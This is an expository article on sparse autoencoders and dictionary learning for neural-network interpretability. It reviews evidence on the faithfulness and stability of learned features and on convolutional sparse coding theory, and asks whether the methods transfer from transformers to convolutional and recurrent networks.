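# Does dictionary learning for interpretability carry over from language models to convolutional and recurrent networks?

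## Sparse dictionaries, convolutional networks and recurrent networks

Sparse dictionary learning describes data as sums of a few elements from a large learned set. Since 2023 it has become a standard tool of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Convolutional and recurrent networks are older designs. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every place in a picture. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

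### Features as directions

A layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called the activation vector, at each position in the input or at each time step. An activation vector with 512 entries is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the entries. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the current word being French or an edge running diagonally through one part of a picture.

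According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction, and the feature's strength is a length along that direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stated the claim in the form that most later work adopted, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If two features with directions d₁ and d₂ are present with strengths a₁ and a₂, the activation vector is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. The features may depend on the input in complicated ways; only the step from features to activation vector has to be linear. The paper argues in part that each layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can read a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

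Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested the additive part of the claim on images. They fed a vision transformer pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the first two activation vectors was close to the third. Photographs of a dog and a cat gave the same result. The test used only ten examples, but the raw pixels did not add up in this way, so the additivity comes from the network rather than the pictures.

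It is less clear how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the GRU, a type of recurrent network, stores a token's position in concentric layers. Results also depend on which feature is tested. In a transformer trained on the board game Othello, a linear read-out of whether a square held a black or a white stone was right only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the read-out was for "my stone" or "your stone" instead.

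Even the circles can be interpreted in more than one way. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) treats them as a challenge to the idea that every feature is a single line, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such shapes can appear when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional.

Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can store more features than that if it lets their directions overlap. This is superposition. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with three colours in a plane:

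- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

The three directions add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours doesn't change the vector. A dark red, with red at 1/3 and the others at 0, therefore has the same vector, (1/3, 0), as a salmon with red at 1 and green and blue both at 2/3. If at most two of the three colours ever occur together, salmon is impossible and each vector corresponds to exactly one combination of red, green and blue. Sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once, removes the ambiguity, but it also excludes white and all the pale colours.

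The overlap between directions also matters, and is usually measured by coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions. Here it is 0.5, the lowest possible for three directions in a plane. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. In the idealised model of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, where each feature is either on or off, a simple read-out can identify the active features in a space of d dimensions if few enough are active. With the best-spread directions, it works for every set of up to order √d active features. If the active features are random, it works with high probability for up to about d/log n of them, where n is the total number of features.

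Small networks can learn superposition without being designed to. Elhage and colleagues trained one to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent nine times out of ten, it kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so one active feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. A small negative bias, followed by a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), removes these false readings.

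### The sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning tries to undo superposition when only the activation vectors are known. It approximates each vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is an atom, one direction in the learned dictionary, and b is a constant offset. The coefficients fᵢ(x) make up the code for x, and nearly all of them are zero. Papers in this field often call the atoms "features", but atoms and features need separate names because a dictionary can contain an atom that matches nothing the network uses, and can miss a feature the network uses.

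A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns such a dictionary. Its encoder computes the whole code in one pass,

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

where W is a matrix of learned weights and c a learned bias. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by its atom and adds the results to b, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to minimise a sum of two terms:

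‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the coefficients, and the constant λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The atoms also need a fixed length, or training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) therefore kept every atom at length 1.

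Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the L1 penalty and trained on reconstruction error alone. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the others to zero, which fixes the number of active atoms directly. It also avoids the L1 penalty's side effect of pulling every positive coefficient towards zero. On language models, TopK reconstructed the activation vectors more accurately than the ReLU version at the same sparsity.

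The three colours make a dictionary small enough to work through by hand. We set b and c to zero and, as Cunningham and colleagues did, use the atoms as the encoder's weights. Pure red at strength 1 gives x = (1, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each atom and gets 1 for red, −0.5 for green and −0.5 for blue. ReLU turns this into the code (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (1, 0) without error. With λ = 0.1, the loss for this code is 0.1, but a red coefficient of 0.95 lowers it to 0.0975 (0.0025 in error plus 0.095 in penalty). Training with an L1 penalty therefore favours a coefficient slightly below the correct one. TopK with k = 1 leaves the coefficient at 1.

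Mixing red at strength 1 with green at strength 0.5 gives x = (0.75, 0.43). The encoder gets 0.75 for red, 0 for green and −0.75 for blue, so the code is (0.75, 0, 0), which omits green and makes red too weak. Allowing two active atoms does not help, since the green reading is zero. The code (1, 0.5, 0) reproduces x exactly and has a lower loss. Other encoder weights would get this mixture right, but no single setting recovers all two-colour mixtures, because the correct formula for red depends on whether it is mixed with green or blue.

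Slower methods search for the best code for each vector separately. Bricken and colleagues tried several but chose the one-pass encoder, partly because they were training on 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that a search might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder closely resembles a transformer layer, so the two should be about equally able to separate overlapping features. This argument is specific to transformers, so any other network needs its own. A small reconstruction error does not show that a dictionary is faithful, meaning that its atoms match what the network computes with. Showing this requires interventions on the network.

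### Three architectures

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer holds one activation vector per token and applies the same weights at every position, which is known as weight tying. Information moves between positions through attention, which lets each position read directly from any earlier one, so no single activation vector has to contain all the earlier context. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) points out that a transformer keeps its whole history accessible and often waits to select what is relevant until it needs it.

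In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid laid over the image. Each position in the grid has its own activation vector. Each coordinate of that vector is a channel, and the values of one channel across the grid form a feature map. A layer with 28 by 28 positions and 256 channels thus holds 784 activation vectors of length 256, or equivalently 256 feature maps. The layer applies the same small window of weights, the kernel, at every position, so each position receives input only from its neighbourhood in the layer below. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) identify two assumptions built into this design, that nearby things matter most to each other and that the same rule applies everywhere. The second assumption leads to equivariance, which means that if the image shifts, the feature maps shift with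 it, apart from effects at the borders and wherever the network lowers the resolution.

A recurrent network applies one rule over and over in time:

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here uₜ is the input at step t and sₜ is the recurrent state, a vector in the simplest designs and a matrix in some recent ones. The state, or a layer's output at one step, takes the place of the activation vector. The function F is the same at every step, and Mozer and colleagues show how to unroll such a network into a deep stack of layers that share weights. Earlier inputs are not available to later steps, so the state must already contain whatever those steps need from them. Each step adds an update, or write, to the state.

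These designs differ in how many operations separate the two ends of a sequence. According to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), the number is constant with attention, grows in proportion to the sequence's length in a recurrent network, and grows with the logarithm of the length in a convolutional network if the kernel's reach widens from layer to layer. Some networks combine two of the designs. For instance, a recurrent convolutional network carries a whole grid of activation vectors from one step to the next.

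Convolutional networks and transformers also differ in how interpretable their individual units are likely to be. Convolutional networks apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each channel separately, and Elhage and colleagues argue that this encourages features to line up with single channels. The residual stream, the main pathway of a transformer, has no such preferred axes, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding weights without changing what the network computes. A dictionary for the residual stream therefore has to find its directions from scratch, while the channels of a convolutional network already provide an alternative set of directions for describing its activations.

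### From photographs to language models and back

Dictionary learning began with images. In 1996 Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* described patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of 192 learned patterns, which came to resemble the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. The objective was already squared error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients. The data were pixels, and the coefficients stood for neurons. In the 2010s researchers applied the method to word embeddings, the vectors by which language software represents words. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) extended it to the inner layers of a transformer, where the data were the activity of artificial neurons. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues brought SAEs to language models,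 and the latter group closely studied a dictionary of 4,096 atoms for a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million atoms on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Gorton (2024) returned the technique to images in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applying it to a convolutional classifier.

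### The assumptions at stake

Gorton sampled activation vectors from ten positions in each image and shuffled them before training. An SAE trained this way treats every vector as a separate example, regardless of its source. In a convolutional network, however, neighbouring vectors are computed from overlapping parts of the image, so one edge can affect several of them. In a recurrent network, each state may retain much of the previous one, so the same content can appear in the SAE's code at many successive steps even though the network added it to the state only once.

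The method also assumes that few features are active at a time. This is more plausible for a transformer, where a token position can leave most information about the past at earlier positions, than for a recurrent network, whose state must hold everything later steps will need. The method further assumes that features are directions, and the GRU's concentric layers are a counterexample from a recurrent network. Finally, it assumes that one pass through an encoder can recover the sparse code, which Bricken and colleagues defended by comparing the encoder with a transformer's own layers. Which of these four assumptions depend on the architecture, and which hold for any network whose layers produce activation vectors?

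## What makes a dictionary feature faithful to a network

Whether dictionary learning carries over depends on what counts as success. Researchers judge a dictionary by four properties: its atoms add up to the original activation vectors, people can tell what makes each atom active, a second training run finds the same atoms, and changing an atom's coefficient changes the network's behaviour as predicted. Papers often offer one of these as evidence for another, but a dictionary can have any one of them without the other three.

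### Four properties that can come apart

Suppose a language model has a layer of 28 numbers. One measures how French the text is, another indicates whether the text is a question, and the other 26 record the first letter of the current word, with one number per letter. Later layers use the French and question numbers to predict the next word, but nothing in the model uses the 26 letter numbers.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations exactly without matching the network's features. In a plane where the first coordinate measures French and the second measures questions, three atoms at (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) reproduce every mixture of the two features, but none of them matches either feature. The atom at (0.71, 0.71) is hard to label because it is active on French text and on questions in any language, and another training run could rotate all three atoms by a different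 angle. Removing that atom from a French statement, (1, 0), leaves (0.5, −0.5), which halves the French signal and also pushes the question signal below zero. A sparsity penalty would favour the correct atoms here because they describe a French statement with one coefficient instead of two, but it doesn't give this protection in a very large dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with atoms in every direction can reconstruct any vector perfectly with a single active atom, even though its atoms have no structure.

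An atom can also be easy to label but useless. For example, the only atom in a small dictionary might represent words beginning with W. That label would describe the atom perfectly, but the dictionary would have no atom for French text or for questions. Another training run might produce an atom for words beginning with M instead, and deleting the W atom would leave the network's output unchanged.

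Stability is the easiest property to get by accident. If every run starts from the same random weights and training barely changes them, every run returns the same meaningless atoms. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) suspect that this happened when an earlier group matched atoms between neighbouring layers of Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, because DeepMind had started all of those SAEs from the same random seed.

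Finally, an atom might have a component of 0.6 along the French direction and 0.8 along the direction for words beginning with W. Adding it at strength 1 raises the French signal by 0.6 and changes nothing else that later layers read. The intervention works as predicted, but the atom responds more strongly to words beginning with W than to French. It also captures only 36% of the squared length of the French direction, and another training run could replace W with any other letter without affecting the network's output.

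In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They trained one SAE to reconstruct the activations and another only to preserve the model's final predictions. Both raised the model's prediction error by about the same amount (0.145 and 0.144), but the reconstructing SAE used 69 active atoms per token and the prediction-trained SAE used only 28. However, the prediction-trained SAE changed the activations in later layers much more, so the model reached similar predictions through different intermediate computations. Its atoms also varied with the random seed. Adding a training penalty on differences in later layers reduced those differences to nearly the level of the reconstructing SAE, with 37 active atoms per token. Showing that a dictionary is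 faithful therefore requires checking that the layers between an edit and the output behave as they normally do, as well as that the output is correct.

### The record on language models

The early evidence for SAEs came mostly from labels for their atoms. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model read passages on which an atom was active, write a description, and use it to predict the atom's activity on other passages. The atom's interpretability score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. They compared 150 atoms with 150 directions from each of four alternatives: single coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis, and independent component analysis. The atoms scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but independent component analysis had caught up by layer 4, and the SAE had almost no advantage in the final layer. Atoms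 in late layers may be more complex, or they may be better explained by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them, and the scoring used only that text.

Descriptions that are too broad can also score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every occurrence of "stop" scored well, because the score depended mostly on whether the description covered the active cases and little on whether it also covered inactive ones.

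Cunningham and colleagues also intervened on the model. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should continue with "Bob". They ran a version with Vanessa in place of Bob and copied the coefficients of selected atoms into the original run. They needed fewer atoms than principal components to move the predictions a given distance towards "Vanessa". A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity contributed to it. In a smaller test, subtracting an atom that was active on certain apostrophes lowered the prediction of "s", as in "let's", more than any other. These are good examples of predicted effects, but they cover one task and a few hand-picked atoms.

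In the largest reconstruction test, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million atoms on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. When they replaced one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's prediction error rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on the usual measure, which assigns 0% to setting the whole layer to zero. Zeroing the layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. The compute figure makes the loss look severe, because the last small improvements in a language model take the most compute, but it shows how much the missing 1.8% can matter.

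### Different seeds, different atoms

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the atoms of the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted an atom as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,000 atoms for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their atoms, and two of 131,000 atoms for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in an average dictionary appeared in none of the others.

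Some of the unshared atoms were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, although the atom paired with it in the other dictionary responded to scattered letters inside words. Each run therefore misses some atoms that people would find meaningful. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs.

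Other setups give very different numbers. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports unique matches for only 1.1 to 3.9% of TopK atoms across several language models and their pruned versions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 atoms, and found that the average chance of an atom reappearing was about 75%. Most atoms reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

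The same experiments partly address the worry about seeds. Atoms that reappeared in at least 95% of runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, and removing four times as many unstable atoms did less damage. The unstable atoms also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions changed. The rotated French and question atoms are an example, since each run recovers the right plane but with different axes. This consistency helps show which region of the space matters, but it doesn't help someone name one atom and say what the network uses it for. The damage is also an average over ordinary text, so a rare feature could matter a great deal on a few inputs and hardly affect it.

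Some atoms stay close to their random starting directions throughout training, so their final directions reflect the seed at least as much as the network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input. Many of their atoms were copies of single neurons, and these no longer resembled their starting directions after training. In the TopK versions, the other atoms had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions, and many stayed above 0.8.

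### Random networks and random atoms

Interpretability scores may not measure what a network has learned, because they can be high even when its weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters after replacing the weights with random ones of the same mean and variance (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). At the largest size, the interpretability scores of the trained and random models overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. A consistent vector for each token therefore seems to be enough for a high score.

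Most atoms in the random networks responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while atoms in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse and that a random network mostly preserves this structure. If so, the SAE describes the random network correctly, and the problem is that an atom can get a perfect score for recognising a word. The problem may also depend on model size and the kind of data. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer transformers, and SAEs on transformers trained on chess had also done much better than SAEs on random ones.

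The problem also occurs outside text. The network in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) processes jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions. Standard SAE quality measures did not distinguish the trained network from an untrained copy, or from activations whose coordinates had been shuffled independently of each other. A method can pass this kind of check, though. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw coordinates of language models without training a dictionary. Its unsupervised search covered 200 candidates in each of three untrained model copies, and returned nothing in two and one incoherent result in the third.

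Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline, each atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on classifying text with a single atom (0.69 against 0.72), and matched them on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). In the editing test, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it predicts Parisians speak.

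This baseline constrains the atoms less than it seems to. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A stricter baseline, which freezes the atoms completely, did worse on some tests. It explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and its editing scores were around 0.6. On single-atom classification, it still equalled a trained SAE in one setting, at 0.70. With tens of thousands of atoms, one will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

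### Five premises for transfer

The case for using an SAE on any network, transformer or not, rests on five premises:

1. The network's features are linear in its activations.
2. Only a few features are active at once.
3. The vector given to the SAE is the right unit to decompose.
4. Training finds the true atoms.
5. The available tests would reveal a failure.

If all five hold, atoms that pass the tests are features the network uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists limitations of dictionary learning that are relevant to several of the five.

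The usual argument for linearity, that layers take weighted sums of their inputs, also applies to convolutional and recurrent networks. But the evidence supports only the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, and a complete inventory of a network's features would need the strong form. Sharkey and colleagues list this gap among the method's limitations. When linearity fails, an SAE's results may show little sign of it. If a network stores the hours of the clock on a circle, twelve evenly spaced atoms can reconstruct every point on it, using one atom at a time, with at most 7% of the squared length missing. Each atom would get a sensible label, and the circle would go unnoticed. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs trained from different seeds may divide such a shape into different sets of directions.

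The best argument for sparsity concerns the world rather than the network, since most objects are absent from any given picture and most topics from any given sentence. However, Sharkey and colleagues regard sparsity as a poor proxy for what researchers want. Suppose a network represents "starts with L" and "lion" separately. Encoding the word "lion" takes two coefficients, but only one if a single atom combines both directions. Training favours the combined atom, and the "starts with L" atom does not activate on "lion", so it is wrong to label it as a feature for all words starting with L. Researchers call this feature absorption. Sparsity also depends on the task. Heap and colleagues note that a useful concept in a board game, such as a knight fork in chess, need not be rare in the way that an unusual word is.

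In a transformer, the residual stream at one token is a natural vector to decompose, because later layers get their information about that token from it. But even in a transformer, the choice of what to decompose is not always clear. Sharkey and colleagues write that dictionary learning does not apply straightforwardly to all architectures, meaning that a network can spread one feature over several layers, or over several attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. An SAE trained on one layer or one head then captures only part of the feature. Similarly, a convolutional network can spread a feature over neighbouring positions, and a recurrent network can spread one over successive time steps.

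The hope that training finds the true atoms has some mathematical support. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that, under four conditions, an SAE trained on part of the data converges to the same atoms as one trained on all of it as the amount of data grows. Both SAEs must have the same objective, the average loss on the data must approach its true value, training must approach the best solution for the data, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the atoms. None of these conditions is specific to transformers, so the theorem applies to any network that meets them. However, the seed experiments cast doubt on uniqueness. In the paper's tests on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of atoms after 5 million tokens of training closely matched those of a dictionary trained on 500 million, rising to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction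 was already close to its final level after 5 million.

Agreement between runs would not prove that the atoms are right. Testing that requires data whose true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and three other types recovered 7 to 9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the directions they recovered were common ones. Even with the right atoms, the one-pass encoder can get a mixture wrong, as it did with red and green.

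Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, blame the instability on the SAE's objective, which concerns one layer's activations and leaves out how the network produces and uses them. They treat a transformer's layers as successive steps of a dynamical system and estimate its spectrum, a set of numbers describing how the system evolves. Under their assumptions, enough data determines the spectrum uniquely. But on the Alice-and-Bob task, the directions associated with the spectrum predicted the effects of interventions worse than principal components did, though better than random directions. A recurrent network fits this picture more naturally than a transformer because it applies one rule at every step, but the experiments covered only transformers.

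The last premise, that tests would reveal a failure, is now the easiest to check. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. The best was a version of the classification test with 113 datasets instead of 5. It gave nearly the same score in repeated runs on the same SAE, and its scores distinguished very different SAEs. On artificial data with known directions, classification scores tended to rise with the quality of the dictionary, but they saturated too early. With 16 atoms allowed, accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost every dictionary, even though the average cosine between atoms and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

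Two of the intervention tests did much worse. One trains a classifier on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is male, then deletes the atoms most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. A dictionary built from the true directions scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The other test deletes the atoms tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether classifiers for other classes keep working. With 500 atoms deleted, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. Using an intervention therefore doesn't guarantee a good test, because the score also depends on the classifier and on how many atoms the test deletes.

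Researchers built these benchmarks for language models, around concepts such as professions and cities, so other architectures need tests of their own. The controls transfer more easily, because researchers can train the same SAE on an untrained copy of any network, or freeze its atoms at random directions. The untrained copy matters especially for image networks, since even random convolutional weights compute local sums of pixels, and some of their outputs will follow edges and colours. Comparing the atoms with single neurons or channels shows whether the dictionary adds anything to the directions the network already provides. In a recurrent network, researchers can also replace a write with its reconstruction and check whether later steps change.

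## Weight tying and the theory of convolutional sparse coding

An SAE decomposes one activation vector at a time. In a convolutional or recurrent network, whether a single vector is the right unit depends partly on where the network reuses its weights. Researchers in signal processing have long worked with dictionaries whose atoms cover several neighbouring positions, and they have proved conditions under which the codes are unique.

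### Tying in the network and in the dictionary

A network can tie its weights in three ways, with different consequences for a dictionary:

- Across space, a convolutional layer is equivariant, so a direction that represents a vertical edge at one position represents it at the others too.
- Across time, a recurrent network reads the same directions from its state at every step, but the same input usually produces a different state later on, because the state also depends on earlier inputs. Linear recurrences are simpler, because they amount to a convolution in time.
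- Across depth, most networks have different weights in each layer, and a direction in one layer need not mean the same in the next. A network that applies one layer repeatedly gives more reason to use a single dictionary throughout.

A dictionary can also have tied weights, and the researcher chooses whether it does. An SAE on a language model applies one dictionary at every token, so over a whole text it is a convolutional dictionary with kernels one token wide. An SAE on a convolutional layer likewise applies one dictionary at every position in the layer's grid. If the grid has 28 by 28 positions with 256 channels, the layer's activations are a list of 200,704 numbers. An SAE that learns 4,096 atoms describes this list with about 3.2 million atoms, one copy of each learned atom per position.

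Copies at different positions never overlap, so the SAE can code each position independently, but it has no single atom for a pattern that spans several positions. This matters in a convolutional network because the next layer takes a whole window of positions as input, often 3 by 3, and may respond to such patterns.

### Kernels and sparse maps

A wider dictionary replaces each atom with a small kernel that covers n neighbouring positions. Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2017), in *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, write a signal X as

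X = d₁ ∗ z₁ + d₂ ∗ z₂ + … + dₘ ∗ zₘ

Each dᵢ is a kernel. Each zᵢ is a sparse map, as long as the signal, that records where the kernel occurs and how strongly. The star stands for convolution, which places a copy of the kernel at every non-zero entry of the map, multiplies it by that entry, and adds up the copies.

For example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) and the map (5, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0) give the signal (3, 4, 0, 6, 8, 0). This signal is also a weighted sum of atoms from a dictionary containing six shifted copies of the kernel: (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) and so on, with the last copy wrapping round to the start. In general, m kernels and a signal of length N give a global dictionary of mN atoms. If each kernel also has a value for every channel, the model applies to a grid of activation vectors.

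These copies overlap, unlike those in an ordinary SAE. Two neighbouring copies of the kernel (0.6, 0.8) share one position and have a cosine similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The coherence of a convolutional dictionary therefore depends on how much each kernel resembles shifted copies of itself, and on how much it resembles the other kernels, both shifted and unshifted.

### Counting coefficients locally

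A classic result for ordinary dictionaries guarantees that a code with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zero coefficients, where μ is the coherence, is the unique sparsest code for its signal. This guarantee is almost useless for a convolutional dictionary because the limit doesn't grow with the length of the signal, so it allows no more coefficients for an hour of music than for a second.

Papyan and colleagues replaced the total number of non-zero coefficients with a local count. A kernel of length n can overlap a given patch of n positions from 2n − 1 starting points. With m kernels, (2n − 1)m coefficients can therefore affect the patch, and these form its stripe. The code's ℓ0,∞ norm is the largest number of non-zero coefficients in any stripe. A stripe covers 19 positions for kernels of length 10, and 5 by 5 positions for 3 by 3 kernels in an image.

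Papyan and colleagues prove that a code Γ is the only one of its sparsity, measured by the fullest stripe, if

‖Γ‖₀,∞ < ½(1 + 1/μ)

The formula is the classic one, but the limit now applies to each stripe separately.

They prove it through the eigenvalues of a matrix, but the argument also works with a single coefficient. Suppose two different codes give the same signal. Subtracting one from the other leaves a non-zero code whose atoms sum to zero. Let a be the size of its largest coefficient and k the number of non-zero coefficients in its fullest stripe. The dot product of this zero sum with the atom that has the largest coefficient is also zero. That atom contributes a, and each of the others contributes at most μa, and only if it overlaps the first. All the overlapping atoms belong to one stripe, so there are at most k − 1 others. They can cancel a only if (k − 1)μa ≥ a, which means k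 ≥ 1 + 1/μ. Each of these k coefficients must be non-zero in at least one of the original codes, so if one code has fewer than half of 1 + 1/μ non-zero coefficients in every stripe, the other must have more than half in some stripe.

For an ordinary SAE, with kernels one position wide, a stripe is the code at one position. Any 4,096 atoms in 256 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.06, so the theorem covers at most eight active atoms per position, and fewer if the coherence is higher. The three colours from the first section have a coherence of 0.5, which gives a limit of one colour. This limit is exact if coefficients can be negative, because equal amounts of red and green give the same vector as a negative amount of blue. An SAE with a ReLU cannot produce negative coefficients, so two colours at a time were still unambiguous in the first section.

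### Finding the code

Under the same condition as the uniqueness theorem, orthogonal matching pursuit always finds the right code. It builds the code one atom at a time. At each step, it picks the atom with the largest dot product with the unexplained part of the signal, then refits the coefficients of all the atoms picked so far.

The proof again works by counting overlaps. Let a be the largest coefficient in the true code and k the number of non-zero coefficients in its fullest stripe. The atom with coefficient a has a dot product of at least a − (k − 1)μa with the signal, because at most k − 1 other active atoms can interfere with it. An atom outside the code overlaps at most k active ones, so its dot product is at most kμa. The first bound is larger than the second exactly when k is below ½(1 + 1/μ), so under that condition the method picks a correct atom first. The unexplained part of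 the signal is still a combination of correct atoms, so the same argument applies at the next step.

Basis pursuit, which looks for the exact code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, has the same guarantee. With noise, the limit drops slightly, to ⅓(1 + 1/μ) per stripe. Under that limit, a version with an L1 penalty of 4ε, where ε is the size of the noise in the noisiest patch, includes no false atoms and estimates every coefficient to within 7.5ε. This error bound depends on the noise in one patch, so it does not grow with the length of the signal.

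### A sharp kernel and a smooth one

For a signal of length 1,000 and a single kernel of length 10 whose shifted copies have a coherence of 0.1, both the local and classic bounds equal half of 1 + 1/0.1, or 5.5. The local bound applies to each stripe of 19 positions, so it allows five nonzero coefficients per stripe and about 260 over the whole signal. The classic bound allows five in total. For a signal of a million positions, the local bound allows about 263,000, while the classic bound still allows five.

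A single kernel is the most favourable case. In an earlier version of the paper, Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2016) point out that one kernel could in principle have no overlap at all with its own shifts. With m kernels of length n, the coherence is at least

√((m − 1) / (m(2n − 1) − 1))

Two kernels of length 10 thus have a coherence of at least 0.16, which lowers the limit to three nonzero coefficients per stripe. With 100 kernels, the limit is two of the stripe's 1,900 coefficients. The limit can be higher for activation grids because each position has hundreds of channels in which kernels can differ.

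These limits are worst cases, and typical codes can be recovered with many more coefficients. Papyan and colleagues tested two kernels of length 64 with a coherence of 0.09, for which the theorem guarantees recovery with up to six coefficients per stripe. On slightly noisy signals with randomly placed coefficients, matching pursuit found the right atoms with up to about 40 coefficients per stripe, and basis pursuit with up to about 20.

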